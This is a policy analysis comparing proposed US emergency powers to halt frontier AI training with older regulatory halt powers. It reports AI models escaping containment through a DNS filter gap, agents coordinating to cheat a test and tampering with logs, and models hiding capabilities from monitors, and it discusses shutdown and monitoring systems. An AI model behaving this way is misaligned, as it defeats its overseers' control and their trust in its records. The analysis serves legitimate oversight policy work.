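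A challenge to a final order must go to the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but has no deadline for a decision. It can suspend the order only if it finds that the Secretary acted arbitrarily, abused the power or broke the law. The developer would therefore have to meet the same test to get a stay as to win the case, much as a company must when the SEC suspends trading in its shares.

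The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon after agreeing to hear it quickly. A final order would need to be renewed twice to stay in force through a review that long. Sending every case to one court would at least prevent conflicting decisions like those Anthropic received in California and Washington.

### Copies, derived models and stored checkpoints

An order binds the developer, its affiliates, any company that takes over its business, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them in the prohibited work. The last clause resembles the standard wording of a court injunction and would cover a company that rented chips to the developer, knew about the order and kept the run going. It would also make it difficult for a developer to move the work to a partner, as bus companies did when they reopened under new names.

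Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order still applies to the model if the developer trains it further, merges it with another model, removes some of its parameters, or stores its parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines.

The order also covers models that are not copies if they are developed after it arrives and trained in substantial part on the original's parameters, answers or internal representations (the numbers the model computes while working). A developer therefore could not escape the order by distilling the suspended model into a new one. A model distilled before the order arrived would not be covered automatically, but the Secretary could add it by name. None of the older powers has a close equivalent, because an aircraft, for example, does not produce answers that can be used to make another aircraft.

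This clause extends the order to more models without binding more people. A foreign laboratory that had distilled the model on its own would be bound only if it was working with the developer.

The bill is weaker on stored checkpoints. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk from storing a model, but the Secretary could restrict only development, deployment and internal use. An order could make better security a condition of further training. But if the developer stopped training and left the checkpoint on a poorly protected server, the Secretary might have no power to require better security. The NRC faced a similar situation in 1979, when a company abandoned its radioactive waste site near Sheffield, but the NRC had the power to order the company back to work. Congress could fix this by adding "storage" to the activities the Secretary can restrict.

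### The 72-hour referral

The bill would require each very large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks. A developer is very large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The emergency order could apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

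If a verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. This could reduce the government's dependence on company information, a problem that contributed to the delays over Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX. It could also help the government defend an order in court, because an outside body would have judged the danger first, somewhat as the grand jury did in *Mallen*. But a verifier paid by the developer is less independent than a grand jury.

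The bill gives verifiers conflicting incentives to report problems. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This encourages verifiers to speak up. But the bill's wording could make wrongly predicting a disaster legally riskier for them than missing one, because it protects them from most lawsuits over a catastrophe but does not clearly protect them if a developer sues over a false alarm.

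The Secretary only has to consider the referral. The Act sets no deadline for deciding and does not require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act. The Secretary must report to Congress twice a year on the orders issued, but not on referrals that led to no order. A Secretary who hesitated as the NRC did in 2001 would not have to leave a fuller record than the NRC did. Railway law at least lets an endangered worker sue if the government unreasonably fails to issue an emergency order.

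The public would also learn little about an order's early stages. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security, but need not publish provisional ones. A developer could spend 45 days under an order that only it and four congressional committees had seen.

### Closing the other routes

The exclusivity clause makes section 8 the only way for any federal official to limit a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8.

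Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. In his June letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might use the company's models. If he sent the same letter after the bill became law, Anthropic could argue that the real concern was help with cyber weapons, which falls within the definition of catastrophic risk. The government would answer that it was enforcing export law and had not claimed that more than 50 people might be hurt. The clause would be even less likely to cover the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which concerned the company's reliability as a military supplier.

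To stop officials from citing a more convenient reason, a court would have to examine whether the stated reason was the real one. The bill makes this slightly easier by covering actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a developer would not have to show that catastrophic risk was the only motive.

The clause also covers "any action" that has the effect of limiting a model's release. An informal request like the one that preceded OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 might therefore count if officials based it on catastrophic risk. But a company that agreed to such a request would be unlikely to sue over it.

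### Penalties and a developer's daily spending

Anyone who violates an order could owe up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. This is about 140 times the Superfund maximum of $71,545 a day. A very large developer spends at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months, or about $9.1 million a day, so the maximum daily penalty is slightly more than a day's spending for a developer at that minimum. For a developer that spent $50 billion over the same period, or about $46 million a day, the penalty would equal only 22% of a day's spending.

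Whether the fine deters a developer depends more on the cost of stopping than on the developer's total spending. If a halt cost $10 million a day, the fine would cancel out what the developer saved by continuing. If finishing first was worth much more than that, the fine alone would not stop the developer. The Attorney General might argue that training a model and using it internally were two violations, which would double the fine.

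Executives would have more to fear from the criminal penalty. A person who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to do so, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay up to $1 million for each violation. A court could also order the developer to comply and punish it for contempt if it refused.

The penalty clause lacks the "sufficient cause" defence that helped the EPA defeat General Electric's challenge. Section 8 also bars a developer from contesting a final order's validity when the government sues to enforce it. A developer would therefore have a better argument under *Ex parte Young* than GE had, although a judge could still impose less than the maximum penalty.

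Section 8 does not provide compensation for a mistaken order. A final order with three renewals could extend the total halt past 400 days. A developer halted for that long could make a serious claim, in light of *Tahoe-Sierra*, that the government had taken its property.

### The older powers behind section 8

Most of section 8 has a precedent in other regulators' powers, although the drafters changed nearly every part.

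| Clause in section 8 | Closest older power | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Order takes effect on service | NRC orders | Section 8 requires a danger, while the NRC can also act on a wilful violation |
| Notice first, unless there is no time | Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act | The Secretary must give written reasons for skipping notice |
| Order lapses after 45 days | 30-day limit on coal mine closures | A mine closure continues if officials hold a public hearing |
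| No repeat order on the same facts | *SEC v. Sloan* | The Secretary can move to a final order and renew it |
| Adequate evidence | NRC orders | The developer sees all the information behind the order |
| No early court review | Superfund cleanup orders | A developer cannot obtain a hearing in court by refusing to comply |
| Stay only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful | SEC trading suspensions | An SEC suspension lasts at most ten business days |
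| Secretary must weigh less drastic powers | Pipeline emergency orders | Section 8 has no such duty |

The bill's sponsors do not acknowledge these resemblances. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency order without naming an earlier regulatory power, and section 8 cites only the Administrative Procedure Act, to establish that a provisional order is not final agency action. The phrase "adequate evidence" is close to the wording of the NRC's rule, and the bar on court review is close to that of the Superfund law. The drafters may have copied them or used familiar legal language. The House bill does cite a source for another borrowed rule, its definition of wilful misconduct by verifiers, which comes from a law on liability during public health emergencies.

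Unlike the Secretary of Transportation under the pipeline law, the Commerce Secretary would not have to weigh the harm a halt would cause or explain why a narrower measure would not be enough (see the table's last row). The Commerce Secretary could issue separate orders on the same day naming several developers' models, which would have the effect of an industry-wide order without either of those duties.

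### Criticism and the revised bill

Early criticism focused on other parts of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a whistleblower channel matters for emergency orders too. An engineer might see a dangerous test result before the verifier does, but the bill gives only the verifier a formal route to the Secretary.

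The consumer group Public Knowledge called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" and argued that frontier AI needs binding rules rather than voluntary ones, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models. He also wanted the committee to start amending the bill in September.

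Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, which meets ARI's first objection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on outside verifiers and let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues mention no change to section 8, but their summary is too brief to rule out new deadlines or review rules.

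They also note that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would have few rules to break, so the Secretary would usually have to justify an order by showing danger. The FAA had an easier task with New York Helicopter Charter, because the company had left a required post vacant.

States may also be able to order halts. The exclusivity clause in the July text binds only federal officials, and its limits on state law cover transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but not halt orders. A developer could persuade the Commerce Secretary to lift a federal order and still have to stop training under a state order.

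## Other designs for an AI halt order: another agency, a licence, or a judge first

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model and would involve judges only afterward. Four other proposals from the second half of 2026 assign the decision differently. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

| Proposal | Who decides | What justifies a halt | Does it reach training? |
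|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened | Doubtful |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger | Yes, through limits on capability growth |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Nothing further, because release needs approval | The approval rule covers only release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The blocking power covers release and use |

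### Homeland Security and the kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require companies to prepare for an order by maintaining the technical means to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

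- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. An AI agent that deleted a customer's files on its own initiative might qualify, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The bill therefore allows an order after a fairly small incident, but not to prevent a large one that officials expect.

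The company would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the model's parameters. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied, the reverse of the coal mining law's default. The bill does not limit how long an order can last and sets no standard of evidence. But a company could go to the D.C. Circuit on the day it received the order, and the bill does not prevent that court from staying the order.

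The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, for disobeying an order, but only after notice and a hearing. Another clause weakens this threat by excusing a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed when it was needed could argue that this clause excused the violation.

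The bill may not cover training runs. Its text never mentions training, and the actions it lists suit a model already in use. A company is covered only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and an unreleased model has no earnings to count toward that threshold.

The government could reply that a developer's released models bring it under the bill, which then covers its unreleased models too. The definition of covered technology requires only that development used more than $100 million of computing power. At $2 an hour per chip, a run on 50,000 chips would pass that threshold after about six weeks. The list of actions the Secretary may order is also open-ended. On this reading, the Secretary could stop further training of a model that had hidden its abilities from a monitor.

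The bill's exclusion of incidents during "structured testing" is a bigger obstacle. The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). But OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), so it could claim the exclusion. The government could reasonably argue that the test ended once the agents attacked another company. It could not make that argument if a developer learned from a test that its half-trained model could help build a weapon, because no incident would have occurred. The sponsors also cited the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, but a flaw in a model's safeguards is probably not an incident either.

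At most, the bill could therefore stop training after a model had misbehaved outside a test. That power might shrink if Congress passed both July bills unchanged. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would block a Homeland Security order based on catastrophic risk, since the Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8.

### Limits on growth, and a licence to release

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and released a discussion draft in December. It is the only one of the four proposals known to address the pace of AI development directly. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit what goes into a model's development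 and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

Such limits would make a halt order easier to justify. Suppose CAISI limited a developer's next model to 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, and the logs showed 6 × 10²⁶. An official could cite the logs to justify stopping the run, without proving that the model was dangerous. A limit on capabilities would be harder to enforce, because the two sides could argue about how to measure them.

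The Commerce Secretary would also be able to issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described this as "targeted emergency authority" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors promised civil penalties and due process there, but did not say how large the penalties would be, how long an order could last or who would hear an appeal.

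Most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If it passed in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would probably not yet have the government evaluators whom the bill would place inside AI companies, and so would have to rely on the developer's own tests.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the developer could not release it while the regulator was still deciding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a framework with the opposite default, in which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. Under that framework, the evaluation requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet the deadline. Under MONITOR, a staff shortage would delay releases instead,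 and a government shutdown like the one in October 2025 could stop every new release.

That default would prevent delays like those over Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX, but only at release. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in included one that OpenAI had not released, so an approval rule alone would not have prevented it. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors within AI companies, who might catch such a problem earlier. MONITOR assigns model evaluation to independent verification organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, which favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators.

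### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government authority to block or delay the deployment of models that posed catastrophic risks. The four risks were biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated development of AI (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic then turned this proposal into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

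The draft would let the government block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the scale set in the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That list omits accelerated AI development, the June risk most closely tied to training, although the draft deals with it elsewhere.

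Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a halt order and make its own detailed case, even if an independent evaluator had already reported the danger. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk.

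Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Listing only the harms of an order would encourage a doubtful judge to refuse one, though the omission may matter less than Calvin fears, because the judge would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law.

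Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they checked. He expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The government would depend on the evaluators to learn of a danger, so weak audits would lead to fewer petitions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the wording on state laws and was open to discussing the burden of proof and the risk threshold, which came from California law. He also wrote that the draft would leave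 export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it would not protect a developer from another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### Agency first or judge first

Cimino compared the court route to the procedure for urgent workplace dangers. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal judge to stop a practice that could kill or seriously injure someone before the ordinary process would end it. The judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the employer, but only for up to five days. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, replied that this procedure already amounts to stopping first and arguing later. He wants the same for frontier AI, with an agency order that a developer can quickly challenge in court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that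 Senate negotiators were considering that sequence in September for blocking releases.

A judge can issue a restraining order within hours if an official provides a sworn statement and the danger is simple. The judge can then punish disobedience as contempt, whereas an agency whose order a developer ignores has to go to court anyway. But section 13 works quickly because the first decision needs little proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would require a detailed case, give no deference and weigh the harms, so a dispute over test results could last weeks. In Anthropic's own dispute with the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. That was 17 days after the company sued.

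The harm from waiting for a judge depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose a regulator wants to order ten halts over several years, and three would be mistakes. Each mistaken 45-day order costs a developer $450 million. If a judge must approve every order first, takes two days and catches two of the three mistakes, developers save $900 million. The seven justified halts each start two days later, which exposes the public to the danger for 14 more days in total. Requiring a judge's approval is therefore worthwhile if the expected damage is below about $64 million for each day of delay.

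For a $1 billion disaster, the threshold in Anthropic's draft, going to a judge first is better unless the chance of disaster is above 6% a day. For a $1 trillion disaster, a chance of 1 in 16,000 a day is enough to favour letting the agency act without a judge. If the judge took six hours instead of two days, that figure would rise to about 1 in 2,000. These calculations assume that the judge never refuses a justified request, so they overstate the case for going to court first.

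Mowshowitz is concerned with the larger disaster. He argues that losing control of AI could be permanent, whereas workplace accidents are ordinary dangers. Cimino's comparison fits the smaller disaster. For most training runs, a day's wait adds little risk, because a model usually has to be used, stolen or let loose before it can hurt anyone. But a day may be too long if the model has live internet access, as some did in 2026.

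People who want the agency to act before a court does must also assume that officials will use the power honestly, or that a court will correct them soon enough. The California ruling in Anthropic's case and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 give developers reason to doubt both. An official who can stop a company without a judge's approval can also extract concessions by threatening to do so. If approval were required, the company could refuse and make the official persuade a judge.

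Judges are only a partial safeguard, however. The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon in the same dispute. A court that defers to officials on national security might approve a bad halt order within hours and make it look more legitimate than it is.

The case for going to a judge first assumes that officials would be willing to go to court. The CPSC's long neglect of its emergency court power suggests that they might not be. A hesitant official who must persuade a sceptical judge has one more reason to wait. The agency also holds the technical evidence and can act on less proof than the full case that Anthropic's draft requires.

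For a training run, the better sequence is an agency order that takes effect at once and lapses after about five days unless a judge extends it. The judge would decide only whether adequate evidence supported the halt, and could see confidential test results in private. A mistaken order would then cost the developer about $50 million instead of $450 million. The five-day limit would have to cover successive orders combined, or officials could keep renewing the halt without a judge's review.

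## What the cases share, and what carries over to a training run

The powers differ most in how much proof an agency needs and how soon anyone checks its decision. In the table, "first review" means the recipient's earliest chance to get a ruling on the order. The last row describes a bill.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | First review | Duration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine closure | Violation, plus immediate danger or imminent environmental harm | Interior Secretary, through inspectors | 5 days after a request for relief | 30 days, unless officials hold a public hearing | None |
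| NRC order | Hazard or wilful violation, on adequate evidence | Senior NRC official | About 15 days after a motion, in theory | No limit | None |
| FAA certificate suspension | Emergency affecting safety | FAA's senior lawyers | 5 days after a petition | No limit | Legal fees at most |
| FAA grounding directive | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | FAA | Federal appeals court, no deadline | No limit | None |
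| Pipeline or railway emergency order | Urgent hazard of death or serious harm | Secretary of Transportation | 30 days after a petition | No limit, but can lapse if the petition goes unanswered | None |
| Truck or bus company shutdown | Violation posing an imminent hazard | Motor carrier agency | 10 days | No limit | None |
| Trading suspension | SEC's opinion that investors need protection | SEC commissioners | Petition, no deadline | 10 business days | None |
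| Food distribution halt or plant suspension | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | FDA commissioner | Hearing within about 2 days | No limit | None |
| Consumer product recall | Substantial product hazard | CPSC commissioners | Before the order | No limit | None |
| Hazardous-waste cleanup order | Possible imminent and substantial endangerment | EPA | When the EPA sues or refuses to repay | Until the work is done | Cleanup costs, if the company wins |
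| Stop-work order | None needed | Contracting officer | Claim for costs afterwards | 90 days, or longer if the company agrees | Added cost of the contract |
| Export licence letter | Commerce Department's view that an export needs a licence | Commerce Department | Narrow court claims only | No limit | None |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Risk that a supplier may manipulate a product | Defense Secretary | Federal appeals court, no deadline | No limit | None |
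| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk, on adequate evidence | Commerce Secretary | 30 days after applying for a hearing | 45 days, then renewable 90-day final orders | None |

Some laws that require little proof protect the people they regulate in other ways. The SEC needs only its own opinion, but its order ends after ten business days. A contracting officer does not need to show any danger, but the government pays for the pause. The FDA can close a food plant on a reasonable probability of serious harm, but the owner can have a hearing within two business days. Coal mining law gives operators more protection than any of these. It sets a demanding standard for issuing an order, requires an answer within five days and imposes a 30-day limit.

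Other powers lack this balance. The NRC can keep an order in force indefinitely on adequate evidence, and a licensing board took six weeks to review Joseph Shea's ban. The EPA can act on a possible danger and avoid early review, although a company can refuse to comply and wait for a lawsuit. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had no published standard of proof, no hearing and no end date.

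The FRONTIER Act falls in between. It pairs the NRC's evidence standard with a 45-day limit, which is long for an order that the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination. A mine inspector's superiors can also correct a mistake within days, but the Secretary has no superior in the department. A developer would need a court to correct the Secretary's mistake, and the bill doesn't allow court review until there is a final order.

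Hardly any of these laws compensate a company for business it loses to a mistaken order. The company's main protection is therefore that the order ends quickly, either by expiring or by being overturned.

### When to act before a hearing

Suppose an official can either halt a training run now or hold a hearing first. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the loss that the official prevents by not waiting for the hearing, and *C* the cost of a needless halt until a review corrects it. The expected cost of waiting is *pL*, and the expected cost of acting first is (1 − *p*)*C*. The official should act first if:

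*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

Suppose *L* is $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for property damage, and a halt costs the developer $10 million a day. If the review takes 45 days, *C* is $450 million, and the official should act first only if *p* is above 450/1,450, or 31%. If the review takes five days, *C* is $50 million and the threshold for *p* falls to about 5%. An official who puts the chance of danger at 15% should therefore hold the hearing first if the review takes 45 days, but halt the run at once if it takes five.

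The adequate evidence standard has no official percentage, but a 5% suspicion would probably not meet it. If the first review came within days, Congress could reasonably let a halt begin on weaker evidence and require adequate evidence at the review. Even if the review took 45 days, a 1 in 2,200 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would justify a halt.

The test treats *L* as fixed, which suits a danger that could do all its harm within days, such as a model with live internet access. If the risk builds evenly over 45 days, a hearing that takes five days leaves time for only a ninth of the harm. *L* is then about $111 million, and the official again needs a *p* of 31%. Faster review makes either mistake cheaper, but it strengthens the case for acting before a hearing only when the harm could come quickly.

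The test also assumes that the review always corrects a mistake. If reviewers wrongly upheld a quarter of needless halts, and those lasted the full 45 days, a needless halt under the five-day procedure would cost $150 million on average. The official would then need a *p* of 13% instead of 5%.

Narrowing the order can change the result more than speeding up the hearing. Suppose cutting a run off from the internet costs the developer $500,000 a day. Even with a 45-day review, a needless order would cost $22.5 million, and the official should act before the hearing if *p* is above about 2%.

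Nobody will know *p* or *L* precisely. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had decades of engineering data, yet their range for the annual risk spanned a factor of more than 100. The calculation also assumes an honest official, because a dishonest one can choose whatever value of *p* justifies the order.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

The older powers work best when an operator can put the hazard into a safe state, such as cold shutdown for a reactor or staying on the ground for an aircraft. OpenAI's experience in September 2026 is the best available evidence on whether a training run has a comparable state.

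On September 20, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

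OpenAI had announced a stricter procedure a month earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that if staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were to pause the run immediately. The September run continued for about two hours past that limit. A legal order that took effect when served would have depended on the same staff and the same broken switch.

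OpenAI now has a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts it if the system itself goes down. The system covers all research work in which a model produces output, including a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, does not depend on such output. A halt order would therefore have to specify which computations must end. A regulator should also make developers test their shutdown systems before an emergency.

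According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's pause lasted until October 1 and covered training, evaluations, and any use of the company's most capable models with tools. The company evidently did not think stopping training was enough. An order limited to training would have let that internal use continue and left the models' parameters open to theft.

Resuming from a checkpoint is not always sensible either. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run with changes meant to improve the model's behaviour. If a run has cost $10 million a day for 60 days, abandoning it wastes $600 million, more than a 45-day halt would. An order to abandon a run should therefore require a full hearing first, like an order to delete a checkpoint.

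### Who would see the danger

The people best placed to notice a dangerous model work for its developer. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI initially said its agents' goal was to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with help from Redwood Research, another safety group.

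*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated between July 7 and July 13, although each was meant to work in isolation. Within four hours they had a general method of cheating on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

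A regulator investigating such an incident would start with those logs. Operators at Peach Bottom could hide from inspectors that they were asleep, but the plant's instruments were not part of the deception. A developer should therefore keep a copy of its records where its models cannot change them, and a halt order should require the developer to preserve that copy.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). NRC staff spent three days in Stone and Webster's offices before shutting five reactors in 1979. A small team with good access can therefore learn enough in about a week, which is encouraging for an emergency procedure. But METR published its account more than six weeks after the break-in, and OpenAI was able to redact it. The investigators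 said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report still called OpenAI's terms too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB gets.

In November, OpenAI began a pilot that comes closer to the NRC's resident inspectors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside groups that will assess its models and monitoring, using a secure environment on its premises: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups may understand a model better than a government inspector would, but they are there at OpenAI's invitation and cannot order anything to stop.

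The FRONTIER Act would strengthen access to developers' records. According to Lori Trahan's office, licensed verifiers could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, so a model's escape from its test environment might count. The commentary objects that the government could see small incidents but act only on large ones. That slightly overstates the limit, because the government could also act on a risk of a large disaster, but an official would still have to explain how a harmless escape indicated a risk of a $1 billion loss.

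### What would count as a fix

Part of OpenAI's September problem was as easy to check as the door plug on a 737-9. Staff could close the gap in the filter, repair the automatic shutdown and test both. A regulator could order those steps and check them within days.

It is much harder to show that a model will not look for another gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that an activity's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

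A halt order should therefore treat the two problems separately. If the problem is a broken safeguard, the halt should end once the developer has fixed it, even if nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour. If the behaviour itself is the danger, the order should name the tests the model must pass and who will judge them. OpenAI decided for itself when its pause would end. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that outsiders cannot check.

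### Rivals that keep training

When OpenAI announced its earlier pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. A regulator that halts one developer has to consider whether a competitor will soon create the same danger.

This lowers *L*. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival's model would cause the same $1 billion loss anyway. Halting the first developer then prevents only $500 million of expected harm. The official should act first if *p* is above 47% with a 45-day review, up from 31%, or above 9% with a five-day review. The adjustment matters for a capability that several companies are about to reach, such as help with designing a weapon. It matters much less for a model escaping through a hole in one company's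 network, because no rival was about to cause that harm.

Developers that agree among themselves to pause risk an antitrust suit. TechSpot reported that public calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slowdown had already helped prompt one. An official could halt several developers on the same day without exposing them to the same claim, because companies that obey separate government orders are not agreeing with one another.

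No US order can bind a laboratory in China. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Foreign competition is a strong argument against a year-long halt but a weak one against a five-day halt, because a leading developer would lose little of its lead in five days.

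### Whether a halt restrains speech

A developer might argue that an order to stop training violates the First Amendment by preventing it from creating something that communicates. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system was too slow and left it to the exhibitor to sue. In an earlier Maryland case, the first court ruling had taken four months. The Court held that the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film. Any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

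Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would fail this test, because it leaves it to the developer to sue and delays court review. The developer could probably raise this objection early, as a constitutional claim.

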